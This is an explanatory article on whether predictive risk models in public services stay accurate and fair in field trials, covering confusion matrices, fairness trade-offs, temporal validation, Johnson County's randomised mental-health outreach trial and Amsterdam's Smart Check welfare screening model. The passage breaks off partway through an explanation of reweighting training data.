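# Field trials of predictive risk models in public services: does accuracy hold up on new cases?

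## Why a risk model tested on past records must be tested again in use

A risk model is a statistical model that scores each case by how likely an outcome is, such as a hygiene violation in a restaurant or a person's return to jail. Public agencies use these scores because they have more cases than their staff can handle. A city cannot inspect every kitchen each month, for example, and a tax office cannot audit every firm. Developers usually judge a model on past records, where they already know how each case turned out. A field trial tests the model on new cases in the agency's work and then records the outcomes.

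Tests on past records and tests in use can give very different results. In 2017 Epic, a large US healthcare software company, released a tool to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening condition. Epic claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. (AUC is the probability that a model scores a random case with the outcome above a random case without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.) *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) reports that by 2021 hundreds of hospitals were using the tool, and Wong and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.63 in an outside evaluation. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the same evaluation the tool missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital patients.

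### From past records to a ranked list

*Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical case, a mental health outreach programme in Johnson County, Kansas. Each month the county links each person's records from its jail, police, ambulance service, health department and mental health centre. The developers turn these records into measured facts about each person, called features, such as the number of jail bookings in the past year or the time since the last release. A training algorithm then finds the combinations of features that, in older records, came before a new booking within a year. The resulting model scores every eligible person, and the 100 people with the highest scores form the month's list.

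The outreach team can contact about 100 of the roughly 8,000 eligible people each month, so it hardly matters to the team how well the model orders people in the middle of the ranking. The developers chose their model by its results among the 100 people ranked highest.

### Counting right and wrong flags

Suppose an agency receives 1,000 benefit applications, and 100 of them contain a serious error. The base rate, meaning how common the outcome is in the whole population being scored, is 10%. A model flags 100 applications for investigation, and 40 of those do contain an error. A confusion matrix sets the flags against the outcomes:

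| | Error | No error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 (true positives) | 60 (false positives) | 100 |
| Not flagged | 60 (false negatives) | 840 (true negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that have the outcome. Here, 40 of the 100 flagged applications had errors, so precision is 40%. Selecting 100 applications at random would have found about 10 errors, a quarter as many. Recall is the share of all cases with the outcome that the model flags. The model flagged 40 of the 100 applications with errors, so recall is also 40%. The two figures match only because the agency flagged as many applications as there were errors. If it had staff to investigate only 50 applications, and 30 of those had errors, precision would be 60% and recall 30%.

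The false discovery rate is the share of flagged cases that the model flagged wrongly, here 60%. It always equals one minus precision. The false positive share is the share of everyone in the group who was wrongly flagged, 60 of 1,000 people, or 6%. The false positive rate is the share of people with sound applications who were wrongly flagged, 60 of 900, or 6.7%.

The percentage of correct predictions is a poor measure of a model when the outcome is rare. This model classifies 880 of every 1,000 applications correctly, but a model that flagged nobody would classify about 900 correctly.

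### Why fairness measures conflict

If the applicants form two groups of 500, with 70 errors in group A's applications and 30 in group B's, the base rates are 14% and 6%. The table shows two ways of flagging 100 people and finding 40 errors, both with 40% recall in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal precision** | | |
| Flagged | 70 | 30 |
| Wrongly flagged | 42 | 18 |
| Precision | 40% | 40% |
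| False positive share | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| **Equal false positive share** | | |
| Flagged | 58 | 42 |
| Wrongly flagged | 30 | 30 |
| Precision | 48% | 29% |
| False positive share | 6% | 6% |

When precision is equal, a flag is equally strong evidence in both groups, but members of group A are more than twice as likely as members of group B to face a needless investigation. Equalizing the rate of needless investigations makes a flag much weaker evidence for someone in group B than for someone in group A.

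Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation behind the conflict. With p for the base rate:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

Multiplying both sides by 1 − p makes the left side the false positive share. For group A, this is 0.14 × 1.5 × 0.4, or 8.4%. If two groups have the same precision and recall, the group with the higher base rate must have the larger false positive share. An agency can equalise both precision and false positive share only by letting recall differ. For instance, it could catch 20 of group A's 70 errors and 20 of group B's 30, with 30 wrong flags in each group. It would then find two-thirds of group B's errors but fewer than a third of group A's.

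Chouldechova was writing about a public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to be rated high-risk as white defendants who did not reoffend. The vendor replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both were correct, because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data, from Broward County in Florida, reoffended. When the rates differ like this, a tool whose high-risk ratings are equally reliable for both groups will have different error rates for each. According to *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017), this conflict is unavoidable unless the base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect.

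A model can look biased against either of two groups, depending on the measure. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives an example from the city's first model for screening welfare applications. The false positive share was higher for applicants without Dutch citizenship than for Dutch applicants, 17.7% against 13.7%. But a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often wrong, 39.6% of the time against 33.3%. An agency that picks its fairness measure after seeing such results can nearly always find one that the model passes, so it should choose the measure before the trial.

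### Temporal validation

The most careful test on past records is temporal validation, which tests a model on records from a later period than those it was trained on. DSaPP's *Triage*, a guide to open-source software from a data science group then at the University of Chicago, explains the method with restaurant inspections. With yearly planning, it runs as follows:

1. Define the cohort, meaning the cases to score. Here it is every food business open on the planning day.
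2. Define the label, meaning the outcome to predict. Here it is whether the business fails an inspection in the next 12 months.
3. Pick a past planning day, the "as-of date", such as 1 January 2015. Features may use only what the agency knew before that day.
4. Train the model on earlier as-of dates, up to 1 January 2014. That is the latest usable date, because its 12-month label is complete only when 2014 has ended.
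5. Score the businesses as of 1 January 2015, take as many from the top as inspectors could visit, and compare that list with what happened during 2015.
6. Move everything forward a year and repeat, then choose the kind of model that did best across the years.

The word "knew" in step 3 matters because a record can be entered after the event it describes. DSSG's companion guide, *Cohort and Label Deep Dive*, ties each feature to the date when the information became known. If a clerk entered a December violation in February, a model predicting as of 1 January must not use it.

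These rules guard against leakage, in which information from the future slips into training. The usual alternative, a random split of the records, puts some 2015 cases into training and some 2013 cases into the test, which lets the model "peek into the future", as DSaPP puts it. *On the (Mis)Use of Machine Learning with Panel Data* (2024) found markedly higher AUCs for models with such leakage than for models without it. The inflation was especially large in 2009, when an unexpected shock made real forecasting hard, so a test with leakage can overstate accuracy most when an agency most needs a reliable estimate.

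Temporal validation can still overstate a model's accuracy. Developers typically compare dozens of models on the same past years, so the best score is partly due to luck. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) describes how each look at the test results can influence the next choice of model, feature or threshold, even if no test record enters the training data. Holding back a final period that nobody looks at until the end reduces this problem, but it does not test the model under conditions that the past records never captured.

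### Why a good result can fail on new cases

A model relies on the link between features and outcome staying the same, but that link can shift when the population, the law or people's behaviour changes. Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023), in *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, trained models on Chicagoans born between 1979 and 1988 and applied them to others born in the mid-1990s. A simple model overpredicted the younger group's arrests by 89%. Models trained on the older and the younger group also ranked people differently, agreeing on average on only 53% of those in the riskiest quarter.

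An agency that retrains its model every year would face a smaller change in its data than the change between birth cohorts 6 to 17 years apart. But some changes are sudden. *Bridging the gap*, a review of public-sector models by Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, points out that a new policy can alter how staff collect and label data, and that people who want to evade a fraud model adapt to it.

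**The base rate in use differs from that in the training data.** Precision falls with the base rate even if the model separates good cases from bad as well as before. If the number of errors among the 1,000 applications above drops from 100 to 20, while recall stays at 40% and the false positive rate at 6.7%, the model flags 8 applications correctly and about 65 wrongly. Precision falls from 40% to 11%.

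The developers of the Public Safety Assessment, a US tool for decisions on release before trial, used 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions. Wang and colleagues report that in some places that adopted the tool, the rate of violent reoffending was less than a tenth of the rate in those data, so the tool's thresholds led to too many people being detained.

**The agency knows outcomes only for the cases it selected.** Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A judge who detains a defendant never learns whether that person would have returned to court, and a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan.

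Inspections have the same gap. A restaurant that nobody visited has no known result, and DSSG advises leaving its label blank, but some of the highest-scoring premises then drop out of the evaluation. A precision figure for the "top 100" may therefore rest on the 30 that inspectors already thought worth a visit. (Jail bookings are easier, since a person with no booking on file can safely count as not having returned.) According to D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, this gap arises because the evaluation data come from the decision system that the agency wants to improve.

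Retraining on fresh data does not necessarily help. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small mathematical example in which the decision-maker sees outcomes only for accepted people, and all of those outcomes are the same. Retraining moves the model to the most extreme setting available, because the data include no outcomes for rejected people that could counter the shift.

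**The label reflects past staff decisions.** In this case, the recorded outcome measures the wrong thing. A widely used US healthcare model predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their needs, and it looked fair when judged on costs. But Black patients had lower costs than white patients with the same needs because they had less access to care, so the model underestimated how ill they were.

In public services, the label a model learns to predict is often a staff member's judgement. Amsterdam's training data recorded which applications caseworkers had found worth investigating, and the city admitted to Lighthouse Reports that this labelling was open to subjective interpretation. A field trial that records outcomes in the same way will not reveal the bias in the old labels, because the new labels will share it and the model will appear accurate.

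**Live data differ from archived data** because staff later correct and complete the records. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) used a University of Michigan model that predicts a hospital-acquired infection to score the same 26,864 hospital stays twice, once from the live feed and once from the later archive. AUC was 0.767 on live data and 0.783 on archived data, and 77% of the model's 8,070 features differed between the two at least once.

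That gap is small and not statistically significant, so this study is weak evidence of harm, but it is better evidence about where to look for problems. The model's AUC in the previous year's archive had been 0.778, so the passage of a year, even a pandemic year, did not reduce ranking accuracy. The small loss came from the data feed, which also failed completely on 10 days. A hospital using a fixed cut-off would have noticed a larger change, because precision fell from 3.6% in the earlier archive to 2.6% in live use.

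**Acting on the score changes the outcome.** If a judge sets higher bail because a score is high, the higher bail can make reoffending more likely. Extra support can lower risk, so a model trained on job seekers who received it will underestimate their risk of long-term unemployment once that support goes to someone else.

Acting on a prediction can change the outcome, which makes accuracy hard to measure in use. If an outreach team contacts everyone on its list and keeps half of them out of jail, the predictions will look poor because the programme worked. One remedy is a silent run, in which the agency scores live cases without showing anyone the scores and then checks what happened. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes one for a model that predicts homelessness. In September 2022 the developers listed 100 people at risk, while the process for awarding rental assistance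 continued unchanged. Within a year 22 of them had used homelessness services, close to the figure of about 20 that past records had suggested.

So accuracy can hold up, but a single list of 100 is weak evidence because chance alone could move the figure by about eight points either way. Rental assistance may also have affected the result, since 12 people on the list received it through the ordinary process and it may have prevented a spell of homelessness for some of them.

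### Four questions for a trial

A trial can test whether the model is accurate on new cases, whether it is fair on them, whether staff act on it, and whether anyone benefits. These questions need separate answers, because a yes to one does not imply a yes to the next.

A model's precision for the whole population can hold steady while its errors shift from one group to another, so a model that was fair on past records may not be fair in use. Amsterdam adjusted its model until the false positive share was nearly even across nationalities on earlier applications, but a live pilot showed a bias in the opposite direction.

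An accurate and fair model changes nothing if staff ignore it. Liu and colleagues cite a large pilot by Behncke and colleagues in which employment caseworkers were randomly selected to see a tool's programme recommendations for job seekers. The caseworkers largely ignored the recommendations.

Even when staff have the predictions, the help on offer may not work, or the model may add little to what they already knew. Wisconsin warns its schools early about pupils who are likely to drop out, but an observational study by Perdomo and colleagues suggested that this had little or no effect on pupils' success. The researchers also found that information about the school and district was just as useful for targeting help as individual risk scores. But at Georgia State University, a six-year randomised trial found that advising guided by student data raised graduation rates by seven percentage points.

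However, that result does not show that the predictions were good. Liu and colleagues note that even a weak predictor could improve outcomes by making an agency more consistent or bringing more oversight to its decisions. To show that the scores themselves helped, a trial has to compare staff who see them with staff who do the same work without them. To show that the service helped, the trial needs a control group of cases randomly assigned not to receive it. A silent run can provide neither comparison, since nobody acts on the scores.

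## Johnson County, Kansas: predicting who returns to jail

Johnson County, a mostly suburban area outside Kansas City, ran a trial with such a control group for the mental health outreach programme described above. The trial enrolled people from May 2019 to January 2020, and Rodolfa and colleagues published the results as a preprint in September 2025. They wanted to know whether the model's predictions would stay accurate on new cases, and whether people at high, medium or low risk of returning to jail would benefit most from outreach.

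The county already found people who needed help through referrals, mental health workers who follow up police and ambulance calls, and questionnaires that people fill in when they enter jail. These methods mostly reach people after a crisis or an arrest, and the county hoped that a model could find them sooner. Salomon, Bauman and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing Incarceration through Prioritized Interventions*, built a prototype and found that the 200 people with the highest risk scores had gone a median of 1,036 days without contact with the county's mental health centre, compared with 790 days for everyone else.

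### The model and its results on past records

The later model, which the county used in the trial, predicts whether someone released from jail in the past three years will return within a year. A return means a booking that follows a new arrest or a warrant, including a warrant for missing a court date, but not one that follows a conviction. About 27,000 people qualify at any one time, and the researchers developed the model on all of them. The outreach programme covers only the 8,000 or so who live in the county and whose records show signs of a mental health or substance problem.

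The researchers ran a temporal validation for every month from January 2013 to May 2018. They compared random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, with logistic regressions and with simple rankings such as the number of bookings in the past year. Random forests did best, and the researchers picked the version that performed well most consistently. In the last monthly test, 82 of the 100 people with the highest scores returned to jail within a year. That is 4.8 times the rate in the whole population, which implies a base rate of about 17%. The return rate was 46% in the top twentieth of the ranking and 2% in the bottom twentieth.

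The researchers used these same monthly tests to choose the model, so luck may have raised the figure of 82 a little. A much simpler method also did nearly as well. The model's precision was 12% better than that of a ranking by bookings in the past year, which implies that the ranking would have found about 73 of 100. More than 80% of the model's top 100 had left jail within the previous 60 days, so a clerk could have used the jail's release log to identify many of them as likely to return.

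### How the trial worked

The researchers randomly divided the 8,000 eligible people into an outreach group and a control group, and randomly assigned new people as they appeared in the data. Nobody changed groups. Redrawing the groups each month would have moved some people from control to outreach and made the two groups harder to compare.

Each month the model scored everyone, and the county drew up two lists of 100 people. The outreach list went to the Mobile Crisis Response Team, which tried to reach each person by phone and then by knocking on the door. Nobody acted on the control list. Each list drew on three tiers:

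| Tier | Part of the ranking | Places per month | Method of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Top fifth | 40 | At random from the 50 highest scores in the group |
| Medium risk | Middle fifth | 40 | At random from the whole tier |
| Low risk | Bottom two fifths | 20 | At random from the whole tier |

The rule for the high-risk tier is meant to match how the county would use the model. About half of the 100 highest-scoring people fall into each group, so the top 50 in one group can represent the top 100 overall. Taking only the top 40 would have skewed the list towards the very highest scores.

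The team did not know anyone's tier or rank, so it had no reason to try harder with some people than with others. To keep the same names from filling the lists, the county left people off for a year after they had appeared twice, and skipped anyone in either group whom the team had contacted in the previous two months.

The preprint reports 3,221 participants in the text but 1,523 in the table of group sizes. The results must be based on the smaller number, because nine monthly rounds of 200 places each allow at most 1,800 participants. The table's group sizes for the top tier, 276 outreach and 232 control participants, also give a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points for jail bookings, which matches the published figure, whereas the larger total would give about 3. The preprint still contains the authors' notes to one another, so the larger number may be left over from an earlier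 draft.

### Did accuracy hold?

Successful outreach makes correct predictions look wrong, so the researchers measured accuracy on the control list. People on that list had similar scores and were chosen in the same way, but did not get the extra outreach.

In the top tier, 51% of the controls returned to jail within a year, compared with about 47% of the outreach group. An evaluation that looked only at people on the outreach list would therefore have underestimated precision by about four points. A more effective programme would have made the error larger.

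The control group had access to the county's other services, and 16% of its top-tier members used the mental health centre during the year. The 51% therefore measures risk under ordinary services, which is what the county needs to know because it would be adding outreach to those services.

With only 232 controls in the tier, chance alone could move the 51% figure by about six points either way, so it is consistent with the 46% from past records and far below the 82%. But neither is quite the right comparison for judging whether 51% is a good result.

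The 82% came from the top 100 of 27,000 people. The trial drew on the 8,000 residents with a mental health history, so it had to go further down the full ranking to fill a list. Each month, the limit on repeat appearances also made some of the highest-scoring people ineligible, and people with lower scores replaced them. Over nine months, the two groups' top-tier lists included 508 different people, or roughly 6% of the eligible population. Precision among 500 people should be well below precision among 100, even if the model works as well as before.

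Rodolfa and colleagues compare the result with the 46%. That figure is closer in ranking depth, but it describes the top twentieth of the wider population, about 1,350 people. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) provide a better match in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. They tested models on past records of county residents with a mental health history. Among the 500 people ranked highest, precision was more than four times the base rate of 12%, so at least 48%.

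For the prototype, Salomon and colleagues set aside the 2015 records until they had chosen their model. Of the 200 people the model ranked as highest risk, 102 (again 51%) went to jail that year. Bauman (2017), in *Connecting the Dots for Better Outcomes*, puts the population at about 4,100, so these 200 were also roughly the top 5%.

The pandemic probably lowered the trial's figure. The county jail recorded about 1,100 bookings a month before March 2020 and about 40% fewer afterwards, and everyone's follow-up year included part of that later period. If the controls' bookings fell by the same proportion, and half of their follow-up came after February 2020, about 59% would have returned to jail without the pandemic. This rough estimate makes a hidden loss of accuracy less likely.

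So the model's precision held up on new cases. The order of the tiers held too, with far more returns to jail in the top tier than in the other two. (The trial exaggerates that gap, since it took people from the very top of the high-risk tier and from anywhere in the others.)

The trial did not test whether a simple rule would have worked as well as the model. In the prototype's test on 2015 records, rules with one or two questions, such as whether the person had been in jail in the past year, reached 40% and 42%, compared with 51% for the model. The later model's lead over a simple ranking was smaller. The county could make this comparison on new cases without another trial, because it has jail records for all of the roughly 4,000 people in the control group, including those who never appeared on a list. Each month, it could rank them once by the model and once by past bookings, then count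 the returns to jail in each top 50.

### What outreach changed

Rodolfa and colleagues report intention-to-treat effects, meaning the effect of being assigned to outreach, whether or not the team reached the person. This suits the county's decision because the county also pays for attempts that fail. Some people had moved or changed their phone number, others refused contact, and the team often could not tell whether anyone had heard a voicemail or read a letter.

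The table gives the results for the top tier, adjusted for age, sex, jail history and earlier use of mental health services. The last two columns separate people who joined before October 2019, and so had at least six months of follow-up before the pandemic, from those who joined later.

| Outcome within a year | Control group | Effect of outreach (standard error) | p-value | Joined before October 2019 | Joined later |
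|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the mental health centre | 16% | +10.8 points (3.5) | 0.002 | +9.8 | +11.3 |
| Admitted to one of its programmes | 10% | +4.5 points (2.8) | 0.10 | +0.5 | +8.3 |
| Ambulance call | 17% | −2.9 points (3.2) | 0.37 | −5.8 | +2.5 |
| Arrest | 24% | −6.0 points (3.7) | 0.10 | −7.3 | −3.7 |
| Jail booking | 51% | −3.7 points (4.5) | 0.41 | −5.4 | −1.7 |
| Days in jail | 44.1 | −11.8 days (6.8) | 0.08 | −11.0 | −9.4 |

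Outreach brought more people into mental health care. The count leaves out the outreach contacts themselves, so the increase reflects services such as therapy, medication or case management.

The evidence on jail and arrests is much weaker. The 95% confidence interval for bookings runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 5, so the results are consistent with either a large benefit or none. The arrest figures come from only two cities, which hold 54% of the county's population. The count of days in jail covers only the county jail, so it leaves out time in state prison.

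The estimates for arrests and jail days also look too large for the programme. Outreach led about 11 more people in every 100 to use the centre. If it worked only through that extra care, 6 fewer arrests per 100 people would mean that more than half of those 11 avoided an arrest, although only 24% of the control group were arrested. Those 11 would also have spent about 109 fewer days each in jail, on average, when the average for controls was 44. Outreach may have helped in ways that were not recorded, since the centre refers some people to other providers and does not track those referrals well. Still, the true effects are probably smaller than the estimates.

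The design may also have made outreach look slightly more effective than it was. Both groups had 360 top-tier places over the nine months, but 276 different people filled them in the outreach group and 232 in the control group, probably because of the rule that skipped anyone the team had recently contacted. The trial led the team to call people in the outreach group, so the rule removed them from the list, but it rarely removed controls. The outreach list would then have reached further down the ranking, to people with a slightly lower risk. The adjustment for jail history should remove much of this difference, and the two groups did not differ significantly on any of the eight characteristics the researchers checked.

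Rodolfa and colleagues conclude that outreach worked best for the people at highest risk, affecting their service use, ambulance calls and criminal justice involvement. Only the effect on service use is well supported. The researchers had expected people at medium risk to benefit more, and turned to the top tier after seeing small and inconsistent effects on criminal justice outcomes in the other two tiers. With six outcomes and three tiers, a few p-values near 0.1 are likely to occur by chance.

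The pandemic split is also largely inconclusive. The researchers suggest that outreach had fewer bookings to prevent after minor arrests fell, and most of the estimates are larger for people who joined earlier. But the two estimates for bookings differ by only 3.7 points, and the standard error of that difference, inferred from their p-values, is more than 9 points.

### Why high risk need not mean high benefit

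The model estimates how likely a person is to return to jail if nothing changes, but the county wants to know how much outreach would lower that chance. If outreach cuts one person's risk from 80% to 78% and another's from 40% to 30%, the second person should get outreach first, although a risk ranking puts the first person higher. The county could not train a model to predict this benefit directly because it had no records of similar people with and without this outreach.

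Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, show that ranking people by risk can be a poor way to choose whom to help. In 2017 community colleges in New York sent texts and emails to a random half of 25,167 students, reminding them to renew their applications for federal financial aid. The reminders raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37% to 43%. The researchers then estimated what would have happened if the colleges could have reminded only half of the students. Because the reminders were assigned at random, they could test any rule for choosing students by comparing those it would select who got a reminder with those it would select who didn't.

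| Which half gets a reminder | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| Students least likely to apply without one | Less than a third |
| Students chosen at random | Half |
| Students with the largest effect, estimated directly from the trial | 68% |
| Students with the largest effect, estimated from their chance of applying | About 75% |

Sending reminders to the students who seemed to need them most worked less well than sending them to students chosen at random. A text message probably made little difference to many of them because they were too far from applying. The effect was smaller, for instance, among students who had dropped out during the year.

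The best rule in the table assumes that a reminder multiplies everyone's odds of applying (the chance of applying divided by the chance of not applying) by the same factor. With a factor of 1.3, a student with a 10% chance of applying rises to 12.6%, one at 50% rises to 56.5%, and one at 90% rises to 92.1%. For a small effect, the gain is roughly proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the chance without a reminder, so it is greatest when p is near 50%. Athey and colleagues found that this simple rule beat a more flexible method, which had trouble estimating small differences in effect even with data on more than 20,000 students.

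In an experiment at a US state unemployment agency, the people at highest risk did benefit most. *Catch me if you can* (Hauser, Greene and DeCelles, 2025) covers 9,833 people who had to state each week whether they had worked. An algorithm scored each claim for the risk of hidden earnings. People in the treatment group who reported no earnings then saw a message. Some messages mentioned checks or penalties, and others mentioned how many people report honestly.

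Across all claims, the messages raised the share of people who disclosed work by half a percentage point, which was not statistically significant. The share doubled in the highest of five risk bands, from 3.52% to 7.07%, while the other four bands showed no clear effect. Hauser and colleagues had no audits to show who was hiding earnings, but random assignment makes it likely that the messages caused the increase. The increase was concentrated in that band because a message can only change the answer of someone who has earnings to declare, and the score picked out people who probably did.

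Johnson County's top tier may have more in common with the middle of the student ranking than with its riskiest end, because its members had about a 50% chance of returning to jail. If outreach divided everyone's odds of returning by 1.3, it would lower a 51% risk by about 6.5 percentage points, a 10% risk by about 2 and an 82% risk by about 4. An effect like this would fit the pattern across tiers that Rodolfa and colleagues report. It would also mean that the 100 people with the highest scores are not the best ones to contact. The trial is too small to test this, and it enrolled nobody from the fifth of the ranking between the high and medium tiers, where the benefit might still be considerable.

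### Fairness on past records and in the trial

For programmes that offer help, the researchers measure fairness by comparing recall across groups, because someone the list misses loses a chance of support, while someone included by mistake can decline the offer.

By this measure the uncorrected models did poorly. Rodolfa and colleagues found in the 2020 paper on past records that recall was 50% higher for white people than for everyone else. If the list included 30% of the white people who later returned to jail, for example, it included only 20% of the others. Recall for white people was 40% to 100% higher than for Black people alone, depending on the year. White people were also overrepresented on the prototype's list, making up 79% of its top 200 and 55% of the rest of the population.

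The correction sets a separate cut-off for each group:

1. Take an earlier set of people whose outcomes are known, and rank each racial group by score.
2. Find the cut-offs at which the lists include the same share of each group's returns to jail and add up to 500 people.
3. Take the same number from each group in the next set of people, whose outcomes had no influence on the cut-offs.

The correction brought recall for Black and white people close to equal in later years, and precision changed by less than one percentage point. Results for Hispanic people, who were about 11% of the population, varied more. Rodolfa and colleagues think the correction has so little effect on precision because the list is short. People just below the cut-off are nearly as likely to return to jail as people just above it, so swapping some of them hardly changes how many people on the list return.

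These results all come from past records. For the people in the trial, the researchers do not break down recall, precision or the effect of outreach by race, and race is not among the characteristics they used to compare the two groups. They write that they will apply the correction as they prepare the system for regular use, so the trial seems to have used the uncorrected scores. It is therefore unknown whether the correction works on new cases.

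The top tier is too small for a precise breakdown by race, but the county could again use the full control group, calculating recall for each racial group from its jail records. Equal recall would mean only that the list includes the same share of the people booked from each group. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the booking data will reflect that bias.

Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues (2020) also used recall for a programme in Los Angeles, in *Predictive Fairness to Reduce Misdemeanor Recidivism Through Social Service Interventions*. They write that using recall assumes people gain from being selected, and that a working programme should test this assumption regularly. In Johnson County, there is good evidence that being selected improves access to mental health care, but little that it helps people stay out of jail.

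The question matters in practice because the county still uses an algorithm to direct its outreach. According to NACo, the US association of county governments, a workgroup formed in 2022 meets every month to refine an algorithm that identifies "familiar faces", people who repeatedly come into contact with the county's services.

### Withholding help by lot

The trial randomly left people off the outreach list, including some whom the county had good reason to expect back in jail soon. Rodolfa and colleagues give three reasons why they do not consider this withholding help.

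The researchers' first point is that the outreach came on top of existing services, which remained open to the control group. This is true, but those services reached few of the people concerned. The researchers found that only 10 of the 100 people with the highest scores in January 2019 had any contact with the mental health centre in the following month. The county's outreach to people who screen positive for mental illness in jail does better, though the county reports that it connects only a little more than a quarter of eligible people to services.

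The second reason is that the team could contact only 100 people a month and the trial used every place. Some people had to go without, and a lottery is at least as fair as most other ways of choosing them. But the trial gave 60 of the 100 places to people at medium or low risk, whereas a county that trusted the ranking would have given those places to the people ranked highest. Since nobody changed groups, high-risk people in the control group could not get a place through the model during the trial.

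The third reason, which addresses that point, is that nobody knew who would benefit most. The researchers argued plausibly that the people at highest risk needed more than a phone call and a visit could provide, and the student-aid results show that such doubt is reasonable. Without the trial, the county might have spent years contacting the wrong people. This reason for randomising weakens as evidence builds up, but here the results were too uncertain to make continued randomisation unfair.

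Research ethicists disagree about how far oversight should extend when a government evaluates its own programme. Some hold that a committee should review only what the researchers do, because reviewing the programme too would discourage governments from evaluating anything and would protect nobody. Others reply that an elected government has no mandate to experiment on people without independent review, and that public officials have run some of the worst experiments on record.

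Carnegie Mellon University's ethics board approved the Johnson County study. The protocol number begins with 2021, although enrolment ended in January 2020. This may reflect a later registration, since the project began at the University of Chicago before the researchers moved. The preprint has no approval date and no information on whether anyone asked participants for consent. The outreach was low-risk, and people could refuse it. The use of their records was more intrusive, because the county combined jail, police, ambulance and mental health data on people in both groups. The researchers worked with de-identified records on secure servers, but they acknowledge that someone could still identify the people in them.

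## Amsterdam: screening welfare applications

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to choose which welfare applicants to investigate. Investigators can ask for bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and in some cases visit their homes unannounced. An investigation is harder to refuse than the help Johnson County offered using its model. Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 and tested it in stages, none of which were randomised. The city stopped the project in November 2023, after a live pilot.

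Normally a caseworker screens each application and passes doubtful ones to investigators. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city adviser's figures reported in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening. It hoped for fewer investigations, a larger share of them justified, and less bias than its caseworkers showed.

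Applicants could also gain from better screening, since anyone who is overpaid has to repay the excess. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping people out of debt rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save the city €2.4 million a year.

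### The model and its training records

Smart Check is an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up the contributions of each feature so that staff can see what raised a score. It uses 15 features, including earlier benefit claims, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can indirectly reveal a person's ethnic background. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

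The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The label was a caseworker's judgement that an application was worth investigating, which could be biased. The records were also unrepresentative, because caseworkers had already found something suspicious about nearly everyone in them. The model therefore learned to tell stronger suspicions from weaker ones, and its training data included few of the routine applications that make up most of the city's work.

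### A test with no consequences for applicants

The city first ran the model on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Experts then re-investigated the applications it had flagged. Their findings had no effect on the applicants, which made this a sensible first step for a model whose flags can lead to a home visit.

The city chose the false positive share for its fairness test because officials wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable people. The false positive share is also more practical, because an agency can calculate it by checking only the flagged cases, whereas the false positive rate also requires knowing how many unflagged applications were sound.

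The model did badly on this measure. Besides the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants mentioned earlier, Lighthouse Reports found that it wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city had measured its caseworkers in the same way, which agencies rarely do, and found that they were instead more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

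The table shows how the original model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | +18.5 (12 to 25) |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% | +4.0 (−0.6 to 8.6) |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | +18.0 (9 to 27) |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% | −6.3 (−15 to 2.5) |

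The intervals are estimates, because Lighthouse Reports gives these results as percentages without counts. But the percentages must come from whole numbers of people, which limits the possible group sizes. The smallest group that fits all four non-Dutch figures has 345 people, 61 of them wrongly flagged. For Dutch applicants, a group of 876 people with 120 wrongly flagged fits the figures, except that one is off by 0.01 percentage points. The intervals assume these group sizes. If both groups were twice as large, the interval for the difference in false positive share would run from 0.7 to 7.3 percentage points.

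The gap between non-Dutch and Dutch applicants was at most barely distinguishable from chance on the city's chosen measure, but the gap in the false positive rate was large and clear. A non-Dutch applicant with a sound application was 1.7 times as likely to be flagged as a Dutch applicant with one. The figures imply that 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch applicants were worth investigating, so a smaller share of the non-Dutch group could be wrongly flagged. The city's measure divided wrong flags by the whole group, which made them look less frequent among non-Dutch applicants. This is a reasonable way to compare the burden on whole groups, but it understated the risk to non-Dutch people who had done nothing wrong.

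### Reweighting the training data

The city tried to correct the bias by reweighting, which makes some training cases count for more than others. Suppose the records contain 500 Western applicants, 200 of them worth investigating, and 500 non-Western applicants, 300 of them worth investigating. A common method gives each case the weight that would make the two rates equal:

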